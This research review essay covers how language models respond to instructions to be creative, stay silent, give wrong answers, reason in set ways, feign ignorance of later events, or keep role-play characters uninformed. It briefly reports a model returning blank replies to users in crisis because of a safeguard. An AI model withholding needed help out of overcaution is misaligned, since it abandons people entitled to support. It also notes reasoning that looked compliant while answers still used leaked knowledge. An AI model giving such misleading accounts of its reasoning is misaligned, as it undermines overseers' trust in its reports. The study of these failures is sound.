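where p_i is the share of replies that use idea i. Two equally common ideas give 2, and a split of 80% to 20% gives 1.65. The same formula applies to embeddings if p_i is the share of the variation along direction i.

All five wordings increased variety by the embedding measure. The poet wording increased it most, from 44 to 120 for all models together. The effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which could easily be chance. Under the strongest wordings, the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35% of the replies that could be classified. But the labelling model couldn't identify a single idea in 39% to 45% of the replies to those wordings, compared with 20% for the plain request, and those replies might be either the most original or the most confused.

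Every user who sends "be creative" sends the same words, so a model may keep giving the same creative answer, much as GPT-4o moved from 42 to 37 when told not to pick 42. Adding material to the prompt that changes from one call to the next avoids this. Terwiesch and colleagues report that randomly assigned personas or design constraints restored much of the missing diversity, as did asking the model to reason step by step. Combining ideas from several companies' models also helped, although Jiang and colleagues warn that models trained in similar ways may add little to one another. The comparison with students makes these results less surprising, because a class contains people with many different backgrounds and random personas give one model some of that variety.

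*Breaking Homogeneity* (2026) proposes choosing personas as a set, making them as different from one another as possible so that the replies aren't too similar, and reports more creative results than with the task alone. *Addressing LLM Diversity by Infusing Random Concepts* (2026) uses the simpler method of adding a random word or sentence to the prompt. Adding more words brought no significant further gain, and the study leaves open whether the method helps with stories or jokes.

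Concrete constraints don't always help. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) compares ten wordings of a request for creative uses. The one that forbade titles and colons produced clearly less varied replies than the other nine. Unlike a constraint on punctuation, a constraint on the subject, such as requiring a product to work without electricity, gives the model something new to work with.

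Developers can also train models to write with more variety. *CreativeInstruct* (2026) describes training a tuned model to switch, at selected points in a text, between its base model's more varied style and its usual instruction-following style. This is meant to give users varied writing without making them devise personas.

### Agents left without a task

To observe behaviour that nobody requested, researchers have tried giving models no task. Szeider (2025), in *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, ran six models as agents, which are programs that call a model repeatedly and let it use tools. The agents could store notes and send messages to a human operator. Each run lasted ten cycles, and the model's closing text from one cycle became its input for the next.

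Szeider sorted the 18 runs into three groups. In seven, the agent set itself a project and worked on it. One o3 agent designed a search algorithm inspired by ants' scent trails, wrote a program for it that it could not run, and found four errors by working through the code. In four runs, the agent experimented on itself, such as by predicting its own next action. In the other seven, it wrote philosophy about its own nature. GPT-5 and o3 chose projects every time, and Claude Opus 4.1 always chose philosophy.

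Each model was run only three times, and the temperature was never above 0.2. Low temperatures make repeated runs more alike, but Grok 4 fell into a different group each time at a temperature of 0, so low temperature can't fully explain why the other models were consistent.

Kozachek and Srivastava (2026), in *Read and Ignore*, found much less activity. They ran ten models, most of them smaller or older, as agents in folders of invented office records, such as a hospital's staffing plans or a city's budget proposals. They told the agents "Do what you want", invited them to explore and decide what to do, or told them there was no assigned task. The agents read the records in 97% of runs but produced a file or set themselves a task in only 19%. In 80%, they wrote nothing and continued until they reached the limit on turns or time. When explicitly asked to summarize the files, the agents produced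 something in 86% of runs, but in half of those they never opened the records.

Both studies included Claude Sonnet 4. In Szeider's study, it studied itself or wrote philosophy. In the other, where it was given office records, it typically read each file once and, if it wrote anything, usually wrote a single summary. Its behaviour when free to choose evidently depends a great deal on the material it is given.

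### Is "do what you want" an instruction?

Telling a friend "do what you want" gives permission, and nothing the friend does next would disobey it. But a language model has learned in training that a message calls for a suitable reply. In 32% of the runs without a task, Kozachek and Srivastava's agents stated that they needed an instruction. The agents had no way to ask a user, so Kozachek and Srivastava counted these runs as inactive unless the agents also produced something. When nine of the models received the more directed prompt "Have a look at the files and see what needs doing", they produced something in 19% of runs, compared with 17% without a task. The models seem to treat complete freedom much like a vague assignment.

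Szeider's prompt comes closer to having an expected answer. It describes the agent as "designed for continuous exploration" and tells it to choose what to explore, so an agent that sat idle for ten cycles would have failed to follow it. It also states that all activity must originate from the agent, which amounts to instructing it to act without instructions. In one run, Gemini 2.5 Pro asked about its purpose, and the operator replied that the aim was to see what emerges when an agent can investigate freely. An essay on emergence is unsurprising after that reply. In contrast, nobody asked o3 for an algorithm based on ants; the prompt only told it to choose a topic.

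Rewording a prompt can show how much the answer depends on it. Kozachek and Srivastava did this with two small models. In the folder of course records, Qwen2.5-7B responded that it needed an instruction in 60% of runs with the original prompts, 0% with one rewording of "Do what you want", and 100% with another. Each rewording had only ten runs, but a difference that large is unlikely to be chance. Other behaviour was more stable. Under every rewording, Llama-3.1-8B filled its files with generic text, while Qwen's files referred to the actual records.

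### Unprompted and unrequested behaviour

Szeider calls the agents' behaviour unprompted and suggests it may reveal biases that also affect agents in ordinary use, for instance when their task is unclear. A stronger view is that only unprompted behaviour shows a model's dispositions. If Opus 4.1 writes about personal identity at a user's request, the user learns that it can do so and that it obeys, whereas writing about identity whenever it is left alone seems to reveal something about the model.

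A language model never acts without a prompt, because it computes nothing until it receives some text. This is also true of agents described as autonomous. *GenericAgent* (2026) describes an overnight session in which the agent chose its own jobs, but the session began with an automatic message that the user had been away for more than 30 minutes, and a preset policy limited what the agent could do. The agent in *LLM Agents Beyond Utility* (2025) sets its own tasks in a loop that also includes users' prompts and feedback. *OpenLife* (2026), a study of long-running agents, defines self-directed output as text written without an incoming message. The agents produced little of it at first, so the researchers changed the system, partly by removing instructions that discouraged autonomy, which means the agents' behaviour still depended on what the developers had written.

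This reply refutes the stronger view as stated, but it proves less than it seems to. Dispositions generally need a trigger. A glass is fragile if it would break when struck, and it doesn't also have to break without being struck. People's spontaneous remarks have causes too, such as a smell or a half-heard song. A remark isn't spontaneous if someone asked for it, but a prompt can trigger behaviour without asking for it.

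Behaviour is evidence of a disposition if it recurs under many different prompts, none of which asks for it. By this standard, Llama's filler is better evidence than Qwen's statements that it needs an instruction, because the filler appeared under every rewording of the prompt. Opus 4.1's philosophy is harder to judge, since Szeider used only one prompt, which invited exploration. A user who wants unrequested behaviour can provide files, tools and time without asking for anything in particular, but most of the agents given those conditions produced nothing.

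## Told not to attempt a task or not to reason about it

Someone who asks a chatbot to check one crossword answer might add "and don't solve 14 across". If the chatbot ignores 14 across, it leaves the task undone. If it replies "I won't solve 14 across for you", it also announces this, which is harmless here but would break an instruction to keep quiet about the clue. If it deliberately gives a wrong answer, it has probably solved the clue, because otherwise it couldn't be sure the answer was wrong.

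A person told not to attempt a task complies fully by leaving it undone, even if they do so only out of obedience. Whether a language model can do the same depends partly on the model and partly on whether the system around it lets it do nothing.

### Promising to stay silent

A chat program runs the model after every message, and the model produces tokens until it produces a special one that ends its turn. To obey "Do not reply to this message", the model has to produce that token first, whereas a person can put the phone away. Replying "Understood, I'll stay silent" breaks the instruction.

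*llm last word*, a post on a personal blog, describes a video in which a YouTube creator tries to get GPT-5.2 to let him have the last word. The model responds to each request with a promise to stay silent, then responds again to his next message. Every message he sends triggers another model turn, so he can get the last word only if the model ends a turn without writing anything.

The surrounding program can also override the instruction. *be quiet chatgpt will not shut up* (2026), a post on a Duke University site, reports that ChatGPT's voice mode replied during pauses after the user had told it to wait for a spoken cue. The post attributes this to a detector that triggers a reply once the user has been silent for long enough. If so, rewording the request would make little difference. Google's Gemini waited longer when the user asked it to.

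### How likely is an empty reply?

Formal studies of whether chat models can return an empty text reply on request are hard to find. The closest measurements are in *The Silence of the LLaMbs*, a later post on the blog that described the video. It gives the probability that a model ends its reply at the first token. This was 0.58% for "Your response should be empty", 0.23% for "Generate no tokens" and 0.011% for an empty prompt. The most emphatic wording, "You must respond with exactly nothing", gave 0.0089%, slightly less than the empty prompt. With the most effective wording, an empty reply was about 50 times as likely as with an empty prompt, but the model would still write something more than 99% of the time.

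An empty reply can nevertheless be the single most likely one. The probability of a whole reply is the product of the probabilities of its tokens,

P(y₁ … yₙ | prompt) = Π_t P(y_t | prompt, y₁ … y_{t−1})

so any particular long reply is very improbable. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a reply has 50 tokens, each with a probability of 0.8. The whole reply then has a probability of about 0.000014, and an empty reply with a probability of 0.0001 is seven times as likely. The model will still almost never return it, because the many possible non-empty replies share the other 99.99%. *MAP's not dead yet* (2023) reports that the empty reply was the most likely one for 70.7% of the prompts in a test of the basic version of LLaMA, an early open model from Meta. These prompts were ordinary instructions, so the result has nothing to do with obeying a request for silence.

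*Cross-Model Semantic Void Convergence Under Embodiment Prompting*, an unreviewed preprint, reports that two newer models, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, repeatedly gave empty output when prompts told them to embody "null" concepts, but answered control prompts normally. Explicit permission to be silent widened the effect. This is weak evidence that chat models can return nothing, though embodying a concept is a stranger request than "do not reply".

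An empty reply doesn't prove obedience either. In *DistressBench* (2026), a test of how models support people in a crisis, Claude Fable 5 returned a blank final reply in 162 of 2,154 attempts, although these users needed help. On 46 tasks it did so in all three attempts. *DistressBench* attributes the blanks to a safeguard and scores them as zero, because a user in a crisis experiences silence as abandonment. *DNR-BENCH*, a parody benchmark whose only prompt is "Do not respond to this message", ranks a brick first, and a correct answer to it looks exactly like a crashed request.

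### Giving the model a way to be silent

Researchers face this problem in practice when they test assistants that listen or watch continuously. *Omni-Life* (2026) includes 110 videos during which the assistant should never respond. A run succeeds only if the session finishes normally without any output, and crashes are counted separately. *Duplex-MPE* (2026) tests speech models in conversations among several people. In stretches where a model should be quiet, it passes if a detector finds no speech from it or if it makes only a brief acknowledgement. One model, Voila, passed 84% of these stretches.

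*Can Omni-modal LLMs Understand Spoken Intentions?* (2026) gives models a marker that they can output in place of a reply. Models with fewer than 10 billion parameters rarely used it, staying silent in at most 22.1% of the cases that called for silence. The much larger video-SALMONN 2+ reached 83.2%, but only by using the marker on most samples, and its overall score was 9.6. Models did fall silent when a speaker withdrew a request, but they still responded to conversations between other people. Apparently they detected a withdrawn request more easily than speech that wasn't addressed to them.

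The marker produces silence indirectly, because the model still writes the marker but the program treats it as silence. A text chatbot's developer could do the same by telling the model to write an agreed word when it has no reply, and hiding that word from the user.

### Doing what training discourages

A model can more easily leave a question unanswered if it has another one to answer. *Inverse IFEval* (Zhang, Lei and colleagues, 2026) includes prompts that give a model one question to leave unanswered and another to answer. The benchmark, first released in 2025, has 1,012 questions in 23 subject areas, half in Chinese and half in English, and most ask for something that instruction tuning discourages. Its name refers to IFEval, the benchmark of ordinary explicit requirements.

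The questions fall into eight categories. The table gives the average of the published English scores for 22 models, with the lowest and highest.

| Category | What the prompt does | Average | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question correction | offers only wrong options | 35% | 6–66% |
| Code without comments | asks for working code with no explanatory notes | 45% | 16–73% |
| Instructional induction | makes an easy question look like a familiar hard one | 54% | 38–71% |
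| Intentional textual flaws | asks for a set number of errors | 60% | 14–88% |
| Deliberately incorrect answers | asks for a set number of wrong answers | 60% | 14–94% |
| Mid-turn instruction modification | changes or withdraws a request within one message | 63% | 40–85% |
| Counterfactual answering | asks for answers based on a false text | 70% | 46–85% |
| Counter-conventional formatting | forbids lists or paragraph breaks | 78% | 62–86% |

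Zhang and colleagues' table labels the lower scores as formatting rather than code. But their overall scores are correct only if the lower scores belong to the category with 99 questions per language, which is code.

Five language models judged the answers, dividing the eight categories among them. The researchers chose these judges and adjusted their prompts by comparing their scores with ones that human experts had checked, which raised agreement from 88% to 98%. Agreement may be a little lower on new answers, since the researchers used the same measure to select the judges.

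### Leaving a withdrawn question alone

In one prompt from the mid-turn category, the user asks about types of gemstone, then how gold forms, then how gemstones form, withdrawing each question in turn, and finally asks only how many sides a triangle has. A long passage about gemstones follows, which makes the withdrawn questions more tempting to answer. o3 scored 85% in this category and Claude Opus 4 scored 61%.

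Some prompts replace one task with another, so these scores measure more than whether models refrain from answering questions. In one, the user asks for a summary, then later writes "do not summarize the text" and asks the model to repeat a passage with emojis added. Claude Opus 4 repeated the passage but also wrote the summary. The prompts that withdraw a question also end with another that the model should answer, so a model never has to give an empty reply.

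Question correction tests whether a model can decline a task without being told to. In one example, two workshops make 36 and 40 televisions a day, and the model has to choose their 20-day total from 1,516, 1,517, 1,518 and 1,519. The right answer is 1,520, so the model should point out that none of the options is correct. In another example, Claude Opus 4 calculated that an empty cup weighs 75 grams and found that this wasn't an option, but it still picked one, as multiple-choice questions normally require, choosing 45 grams as "a reasonable middle value".

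### Deliberately wrong answers

In the category for wrong answers, a typical prompt has ten easy questions, such as who wrote *Hamlet*, and tells the model to get only five right. A model that answers "Christopher Marlowe" has followed the instruction, but it is still trying. It has to know at least five answers to get exactly five right, and it usually has to know the other answers too if its wrong ones are to be plausible. It can give an absurd answer such as "a teapot" without knowing the right one, but it still has to keep count. Performing badly on purpose therefore takes at least as much work as performing well. Asking a model to behave as though it didn't know the answer is a different request, with its own difficulties.

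Scores vary widely between models. o3-mini scored 94% in English, while the open model GPT-OSS-120B scored 33%, although it had the best score on question correction. ByteDance's Doubao-Seed-1.6 scored 83%, but when told that it could answer only one of five questions correctly, it answered all five correctly. The wording may partly explain this, since "you can only answer 1 correctly" could describe the model's ability instead of requesting four mistakes.

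Scores also varied with the language of the questions. The reasoning version of Qwen3-235B scored 58% in English and 95% in Chinese, while GPT-OSS-120B scored 33% in English and 14% in Chinese. A general reluctance to give wrong answers wouldn't explain why the same model's scores differ so much between languages.

### Is trained habit the cause?

Zhang and colleagues blame "cognitive inertia". The people who write examples for instruction tuning aim for correct, readable and well-organised answers, and a model trained on these examples learns to produce such answers even when a user asks for something else. This plausibly explains why GPT-OSS-120B numbered its paragraphs when asked to describe at least 23 high-protein foods without bullet points.

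Trained preferences explain other failures less well. A prompt about traffic lights asked Claude Opus 4 for one typing error in the first sentence, two in the second and three in the third. The third sentence contained four errors ("colur", "chosn", "naturaly" and "safty"). Since the model made too many errors, this failure looks more like poor counting than a trained preference for good spelling.

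The experiments also don't isolate the effect of training. Zhang and colleagues point to the poor results of tuned models such as Qwen3-235B-Instruct, which ranked at least eight places lower on their benchmark than on IFEval. But they report no results for base models, and the best performers were also instruction-tuned. Varying the amount of tuning while keeping the prompt fixed, as Jang and colleagues did for random choices, would give better evidence.

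The models can sometimes produce the unusual answers. When the researchers drew 32 answers to each question and kept the best, four of five models scored around 90 or higher. The researchers conclude that suitable training would probably bring large gains. But a model can score well on this measure while rarely complying. If it complied only 7% of the time and its attempts were independent, its chance of at least one success in 32 attempts would be 1 − 0.93³² ≈ 90%.

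Changing the format of the prompt may also help. In *Structured Outputs in Prompt Engineering*, Ye, Bai and colleagues report significant gains on the same benchmark when both the prompt and the answer have a fixed structure.

### Instructions about the reasoning trace

Users may also want to control how a model reasons before it answers. Kwon, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *ReasonIF*, tested this on 300 questions from maths, science and common-sense tests. Each came with one of six instructions about the reasoning:

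- use only a given language
- stay under a word limit
- finish with a set disclaimer
- write in JSON, a structured data format
- use only capital letters
- use no commas

In one example, the user asks DeepSeek-R1 for 10 + 5 and tells it to use fewer than five words when reasoning. The trace starts by restating the limit and exceeds it before reaching the sum. The answer, 15, is correct.

Kwon and colleagues tested six open models, since traces weren't available from the closed models they considered. On average, 15.6% of traces followed the instruction, and the best model, Qwen3-235B, reached 25.0%. When the same instructions applied to reasoning that the models wrote out in their answers, compliance rose to 57.3% on average and 78.7% for Qwen3-235B. None of the models ever wrote a trace in JSON or entirely in capitals, although GPT-OSS-120B was able to write JSON and used it in its answers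 75% of the time. A paper at the 2026 ICML, a machine-learning conference, also found that models follow instructions less well in their reasoning than in their answers.

Even the low scores for traces include some accidental successes. Of the 52 language instructions, 14 asked for English, which many models reason in anyway. The researchers also set the word limits so that about a fifth of unrestricted traces would meet them. A model that ignored every instruction and always reasoned in English could therefore score about 8%.

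But some of the failures may be misunderstandings. The instruction was to format the "reasoning" in a certain way, with no mention of a separate trace. A model could take "reasoning" to mean the explanation that the user reads, and follow the instruction there. The benchmark would still count the trace as a failure.

### Harder problems and second attempts

Models followed the instructions less often on harder problems. Kwon and colleagues compared each model's accuracy on the five source datasets with the share of its traces that complied. The correlation averaged 0.784, ranging from 0.387 for DeepSeek-R1 to 0.863 for Qwen3-235B, and remained positive after they controlled for the length of the reasoning. With only five datasets, even 0.863 would not be statistically significant for a single model, so the best evidence is that all six correlations are positive. Difficulty seems to affect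 compliance in answers too. For Qwen3-235B, the gap in compliance between answers and traces was 69.8 points on the easy problems of GSM8K but 26.2 points on the competition problems of AIME, so compliance fell more in the answers than in the traces.

When a trace broke the instruction, the researchers told the model and let it try again. This raised compliance by 16.6 points on average, though it stayed below 45% for every model. Retrying only after failures can only raise the score, and much of the gain came from the word-limit instruction. Kwon and colleagues noticed that models often write a shorter trace the second time because they are reviewing the conversation instead of solving the problem again.

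They suspect that the cause is how developers train reasoning models. The training rewards correct final answers on a large scale and puts little weight on the form of the trace. A model that reasons in lower case when the user wanted capitals loses no reward if its answer is right.

To test whether different training would help, the researchers rewrote reasoning traces from GPT-OSS-20B to follow the instructions, for instance by removing the commas. Training the model on 238 such examples raised compliance from 11% to 27%, while its accuracy fell from 77% to 73%. Compliance rose from 0% to 35% for writing in capitals and from 0% to 9% for writing in JSON, but the model became worse at keeping to the word limit. Another 715 examples raised overall compliance to 44% and reduced accuracy to 68%. The researchers blame overfitting, because the training questions were quite different from those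 in the test.

### When reasoning makes the answer less obedient

Reasoning can also make the answer itself less compliant, which matters even to users who read only the answer and might not care whether the trace breaks the rules. In *When Thinking Fails*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2025) tested 15 models with and without a request to reason step by step before answering. They used IFEval's 541 prompts and ComplexBench, which has 1,150 instructions with several connected requirements. When asked to reason, 13 of 14 models did worse on IFEval, and all of them did worse on ComplexBench.

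The loss varied widely. On IFEval, Llama-3-8B fell from 75.2% to 59.0% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 86.5% to 79.5%, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet fell only from 90.6% to 90.2%. Mixtral-8x7B gained 3.4 points. Li and colleagues also compared two reasoning models with their ordinary counterparts. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 0.4 points lower on IFEval and 0.8 lower on ComplexBench with its reasoning mode on, while DeepSeek-R1 scored 1.9 and 0.1 points lower than DeepSeek-V3. The large losses thus occurred in models prompted to reason, and the study offers little evidence that models trained to reason would lose as much.

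The researchers read the cases in which reasoning changed the result. Reasoning helped with structure, such as producing valid JSON, and with unusual wording requirements, such as using the letter q six times. It hurt when a model planned the content and forgot a simple requirement like a word limit, or added a helpful translation to an answer that was supposed to be in one foreign language. The researchers also measured how much attention the models paid to the requirements while writing the answer, and it was lower after reasoning. This might explain part of the harm, but attention can be misleading. In Rana's experiments with forbidden words, the pattern of attention was nearly the same whether a ban succeeded or failed.

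One remedy was to train a separate classifier to decide which prompts need reasoning. This brought Llama-3-8B back up to 69.7% on IFEval. But 10 of the 13 models in the published comparison would have scored higher on this benchmark if they had never been asked to reason than they did with the classifier. The classifier makes more sense for a system that also has to solve problems that require reasoning.

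On Inverse IFEval, by contrast, reasoning usually helps. The two Qwen3 Instruct models, which don't write a trace, scored 22% and 14% when asked for deliberately wrong answers, compared with 58% and 57% for the corresponding reasoning models. The two studies can both be right, because ordinary requirements such as a word limit are easy to forget while planning an essay, whereas a request for four wrong answers goes against what the model would normally write, and a trace lets it plan the exception. Li and colleagues' examples fit this explanation, since the wording requirements that reasoning helped with also override a model's usual tendencies.

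### Asking for no reasoning and switching it off

A model told to "answer without thinking" can still start a reasoning trace, if only to consider the request. It could obey by ending the trace at once. *DNR Bench* (Hashemi, Bamgbose et al., 2025) tested something close to this with 150 prompts that need little or no response, such as questions without enough information to answer them. Reasoning models wrote up to 70 times as many tokens as GPT-4o, which doesn't write a trace. Instructions on when to refrain from answering reduced this to 2 to 20 times as many.

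In one prompt, a recipe uses 200 mL of milk, with 60% in the batter and the rest split equally between frosting and glaze, yet the frosting takes 70 mL. A version of Qwen trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning quickly noticed the contradiction but kept working. Hashemi and colleagues suggest that such models don't trust their first conclusion. On the questions classed as redundant in their benchmark, a model must state explicitly that no answer is needed; staying silent doesn't count. With a limit of 1,000 tokens, instructions raised DeepSeek-R1's success on these questions from 0% to 76%, but o3-mini's only from 0% to 4%.

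Many systems also have a setting that turns reasoning off. Depending on the system, the program may insert an empty reasoning trace, already marked as finished, before the answer, or use a version of the model that doesn't write one. Neither method relies on the model to follow an instruction, so the setting is more reliable than a request not to reason, just as blocking a word is more reliable than telling the model not to use it.

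Turning reasoning off to save time may also make a model follow unusual instructions less well. Zhang and colleagues tested Qwen3 models of three sizes on Inverse IFEval, and all three scored lower with reasoning off. Doubao-Seed-1.6 also did best with reasoning on. When the model itself determined whether to reason, it did even worse on the Chinese questions than with reasoning off. Camassa and Shiller similarly found that GPT-5.2 resisted the pattern of earlier replies much better when it could reason first.

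A model with its reasoning trace turned off can still write out its steps in the answer unless the user asks for the result alone. Even then, it does some computation before it writes the first token, as Claude did when it worked out 3² − 2 while copying a sentence about a painting. But the model's layers can do only a limited amount of computation per token, so it will often get problems that need many steps wrong. Turning off the trace and allowing only a one-word answer is probably as close as a user can get to stopping a model from working a problem out.

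## Told not to know something

A researcher who wants to know how well a language model predicts elections can ask it about a past one. But the model's training data probably includes the result, so the researcher tells it to use only information available before a certain date. If the model then gives the eventual winner a 60% chance, the researcher still has to find out whether it would have given the same figure had it not been trained on the result.

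Telling a model not to know something is asking for simulated ignorance, in which the model behaves as though it lacked knowledge it has. A game developer may want this so that a character doesn't reveal a secret it never heard. A company may have a model answer a survey as customers who don't know the company's product, and a trainee teacher may practise on simulated pupils who haven't learned fractions yet.

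Sometimes the model only has to say "I don't know", such as when it plays a character who missed a conversation. But a customer who has never heard of a food supplement can still guess from the name whether it sounds worth buying, and a forecaster always has to give some probability. In these cases the model has to work out what it would have answered without the knowledge.

Elster counts forgetting among the states that people can't reach by trying. A model can't forget on request either, because an instruction doesn't change the parameters that store its knowledge. But the researcher, the developer and the company only need text that doesn't depend on that knowledge, and nothing in the request itself prevents a model from writing such text.

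### Forgetting everything after a date

In *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?*, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) told models that their knowledge ended on a given date, then asked three kinds of question. The first was about facts that had changed since that date, such as who the US president was. The second was about the meaning of words such as "TikTok", which in 2010 suggested a ticking clock. The third was about events whose course depended on something that happened after the date. With a cutoff of 2018, for example, a model should say that the Tokyo Olympics will take place in 2020, because it shouldn't know about the pandemic that delayed them until 2021.

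On average, DeepSeek-V3, Llama-3.1-405B and GPT-4o succeeded with about 82.5% of the changed facts and 70% of the words, but only 19% of the third kind. The Olympics question doesn't mention the pandemic, so the model has to infer that its usual answer depends on the pandemic.

Reasoning models noticed this more often. Averaged over two wordings of the instruction, DeepSeek-R1 succeeded on 71% of these questions and o3 on 51%, compared with 14% for DeepSeek-V3 and 17% for GPT-4o. But asking an ordinary model to reason can lower its success rate. In *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?*, Asai, Lin and colleagues (2026) found that adding "Let's think step by step" lowered GPT-4o's success on the third kind from 51% to 25%. They suspect that the steps bring up the later events.

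Having the model write two short sentences before answering worked better. The first restates its cutoff, and the second recalls relevant facts with their dates. Together they raised GPT-4o's success rate to 66% and Llama-3.3-70B's from 39% to 59%.

The percentages depend heavily on how researchers build the test. Asai and colleagues also scored their results as Gao and colleagues had, counting any change from the model's usual answer as a success. By that measure, and with the same instruction, GPT-4o scored 57% before any of the additions, compared with 14% in the earlier study. They had kept only questions that every model answered correctly without a cutoff, which may explain part of the difference.

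In a further test, they asked Llama-3.3-70B whether each of 900 historical events had ever occurred, with cutoffs set zero to nine years before the event. It answered "no" 72% of the time with the plain instruction and 90% with both sentences. However, "no" was always the right answer, so a model that gave that answer to every question would have scored 100%.

### Forecasting events that have already happened

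When a model sets aside a changed fact, it can usually fall back on the older one. A model asked to forecast an event as if it didn't know the outcome has to judge the remaining evidence instead. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, tested whether nine models could do this on about 470 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting website Metaculus.

The outcomes of 201 questions were known before April 2024, the earliest of the models' knowledge cutoffs, so every model had probably read them. The other outcomes came after January 2025, the latest cutoff, so no model should have known them. The researchers told the models to use only knowledge from before January 2023, asked each question three times and averaged the forecasts. They scored each forecast with the Brier score,

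B = (p − y)²

where p is the forecast probability and y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who always says 50% gets 0.25. The measure of leaked knowledge is

Δ = mean B(outcomes after the cutoffs) − mean B(outcomes before the cutoffs)

The remaining gap should be close to zero if the instruction works and the two sets of questions are equally hard. The instruction closed only 48% of the gap overall, 91% for business questions and 33% for politics and geopolitics. Li and colleagues suggest that models find it harder to set aside events that received a lot of coverage.

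Asking the models to reason first made little difference. The remaining gap went from 0.064 to 0.067 in the six ordinary models and from 0.086 to 0.097 in the three trained to reason. Yet the reasoning appeared to follow the instruction, as GPT-4o found references to later events in fewer than 2% of cases. GPT-4o's verdicts agreed well with those of human checkers on a small sample.

The researchers attribute the larger gap in reasoning models to training that rewards both correct answers and reasoning that looks compliant. But the gap may instead exist because these models remember more outcomes. The result is compatible with reasoning models doing better on the Olympics question, because there a model can work out which fact to remove and then find a definite alternative, whereas a forecast has no definite alternative.

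### Were the newer questions harder?

The gap could also arise if the newer questions were harder for everyone. Human forecasters on Metaculus scored 0.232 on the older questions and 0.243 on the newer ones, counting only forecasts from each question's first two weeks. That difference is far smaller than the models' gap.

This comparison is inconclusive because the human forecasters could follow the news up to the day they made their forecasts. A model that obeyed the instruction perfectly would be predicting the newer outcomes at least two years ahead, but the older ones less than a year and a half ahead. Distant events are usually harder to predict, so some of the gap might remain even if no knowledge leaked.

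Comparing two models on the same questions avoids this problem. DeepSeek-V3.2's training data could include the outcomes of questions from the last quarter of 2024, but GPT-5.1's could not, because its cutoff was in September. DeepSeek scored 0.136 on these questions and GPT-5.1 scored 0.204 (lower is better), although DeepSeek did slightly worse on questions whose outcomes could not be in either model's training data. Each model's scores also worsened sharply at its own cutoff. Leaked knowledge is therefore the best explanation for much of the gap, though the 52% figure may be too high.

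### Why a single forecast reveals so little

In an invented example, a model that doesn't know the outcomes gives each of many events a 60% chance, and 60% of them happen. Its average Brier score is 0.24. If memory of the outcomes moves each forecast 20 points towards the truth, the model gives 80% to the events that happened and 40% to those that didn't. Its average score falls to 0.088, which would be excellent for a forecaster. But someone who saw only one of these forecasts would have no reason to suspect that memory had influenced it.

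Reading the model's reasoning doesn't solve this. In one of Li and colleagues' examples, a model gave a 4% chance of a lasting ceasefire between Russia and Ukraine by January 2024, explaining that ceasefires within a year are rare. It was right, but a sensible forecaster in January 2023 could have said the same. As with the number 42, the problem shows up only across many answers. Here the researcher also needs to compare those answers with the model's answers to questions whose outcomes it can't know.

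It is hard to be sure which questions those are. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, point out that developers publish cutoff dates to warn users about outdated answers, not to guarantee that a model has no later information. The date may cover only the first stage of training, and later information can enter through the human ratings developers collect afterwards.

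In their example, a version of GPT-4o with a stated cutoff of October 2023 answered that it had no information about a meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping that year. When the prompt gave its cutoff as November 2023, it answered with the correct date, 15 November. They add that news reports in October had discussed a possible November visit, so the model may have guessed. If models have learned some outcomes from after their stated cutoffs, the comparison in *Simulated Ignorance Fails* would underestimate the leak, because the forecasts from models presumed not to know the outcomes would also be too accurate.

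### Characters who know too much

In role-play, the prompt often contains information that the character shouldn't have. Many games keep a record of who is present, who can hear whom and which languages each character speaks, and give the whole record to the model that writes the character's lines. In *The Curse of Knowledge in Role-Playing Language Models*, Zhang (2026) tested whether models keep a character's lines within what that character could know. The title refers to people's difficulty setting aside what they know when thinking about someone who knows less.

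In one scene, two mechanics say in Spanish that there is a mirror in the warehouse. The character overhears them but doesn't speak Spanish, and a companion asks what they said. Each scene has a twin that differs only in the object and the place. Zhang counts how often replies name the scene's own object or place, and subtracts how often they name the twin's:

D = mean of [I(own fact) − I(twin's fact)]

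where I is 1 if the reply names the fact and 0 if it doesn't. A model that guesses "warehouse" will be right in one version and wrong in the other, so guesses cancel out.

Across eleven open models with up to 40 billion parameters, D was 67 percentage points for speech in a language the character doesn't know and 72 for English speech that the character can't hear. No model was below 45 on either. One character said, "I can't understand a word they're saying. Something about the parking lot, though." Yet when Zhang asked outside the role whether the character could understand the speech, ten of the eleven models answered correctly in at least 87% of scenes. Nine did when asked whether the character could hear it. D was just as high in the scenes where the model had answered correctly, so misunderstanding the scene can't explain the leak.

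The leaks also occurred with actions the character couldn't see and private messages it couldn't read. They affected choices as well as speech. When a character had to choose between two places to search, changing the hidden fact shifted its choices towards the right place by 49 to 63 points.

Most proprietary models (those offered only as a service) did far better. The table gives D, in percentage points, for the question in which the companion asked directly what the speakers had said. This question produced the most leaks, so the open models' figures are higher than their averages over all questions.

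| Model | Unknown language | Inaudible speech |
|---|---|---|
| Eleven open models, average | 82 | 87 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro (open, much larger) | 71 | 78 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 26 | 8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2 | 9 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2 | 2 |
| Grok 4.7 | 1 | 0 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0 | 0 |

When the character could hear and understand the speech, these models passed on its content in about 99% of replies, so they weren't simply refusing to talk. Claude Sonnet 5.5 also improved with more reasoning, from 26 to 3 points for an unknown language.

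### How secure is the success?

Whether some models leaked secrets depended on the prompt format. Zhang found that Gemma-4-31B never leaked speech its character had not heard in one set of prompts. Changing only the layout of the scene record raised its leaks to 62 points, and to 96 on a new set of scenes. For Qwen3.8-27B, the important change was in the description of the character. When Zhang changed several features together, leaks rose from 0 to 21 points for Gemini 3.1 Pro and from about 0 to 13 for Sonnet 5.5, but stayed at 1 or below for the other four proprietary models.

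Zhang suggests that models leak because they were trained on so much fiction. Novels often translate foreign speech for the reader and report what characters failed to notice, so a model may continue a scene as an author who knows everything. When Zhang told the models to write the line as the scene's author, they leaked about 6 points less than in role-play. This small difference fits the explanation, but it would also appear if the models mostly ignored whether they were told to be the author or the character.

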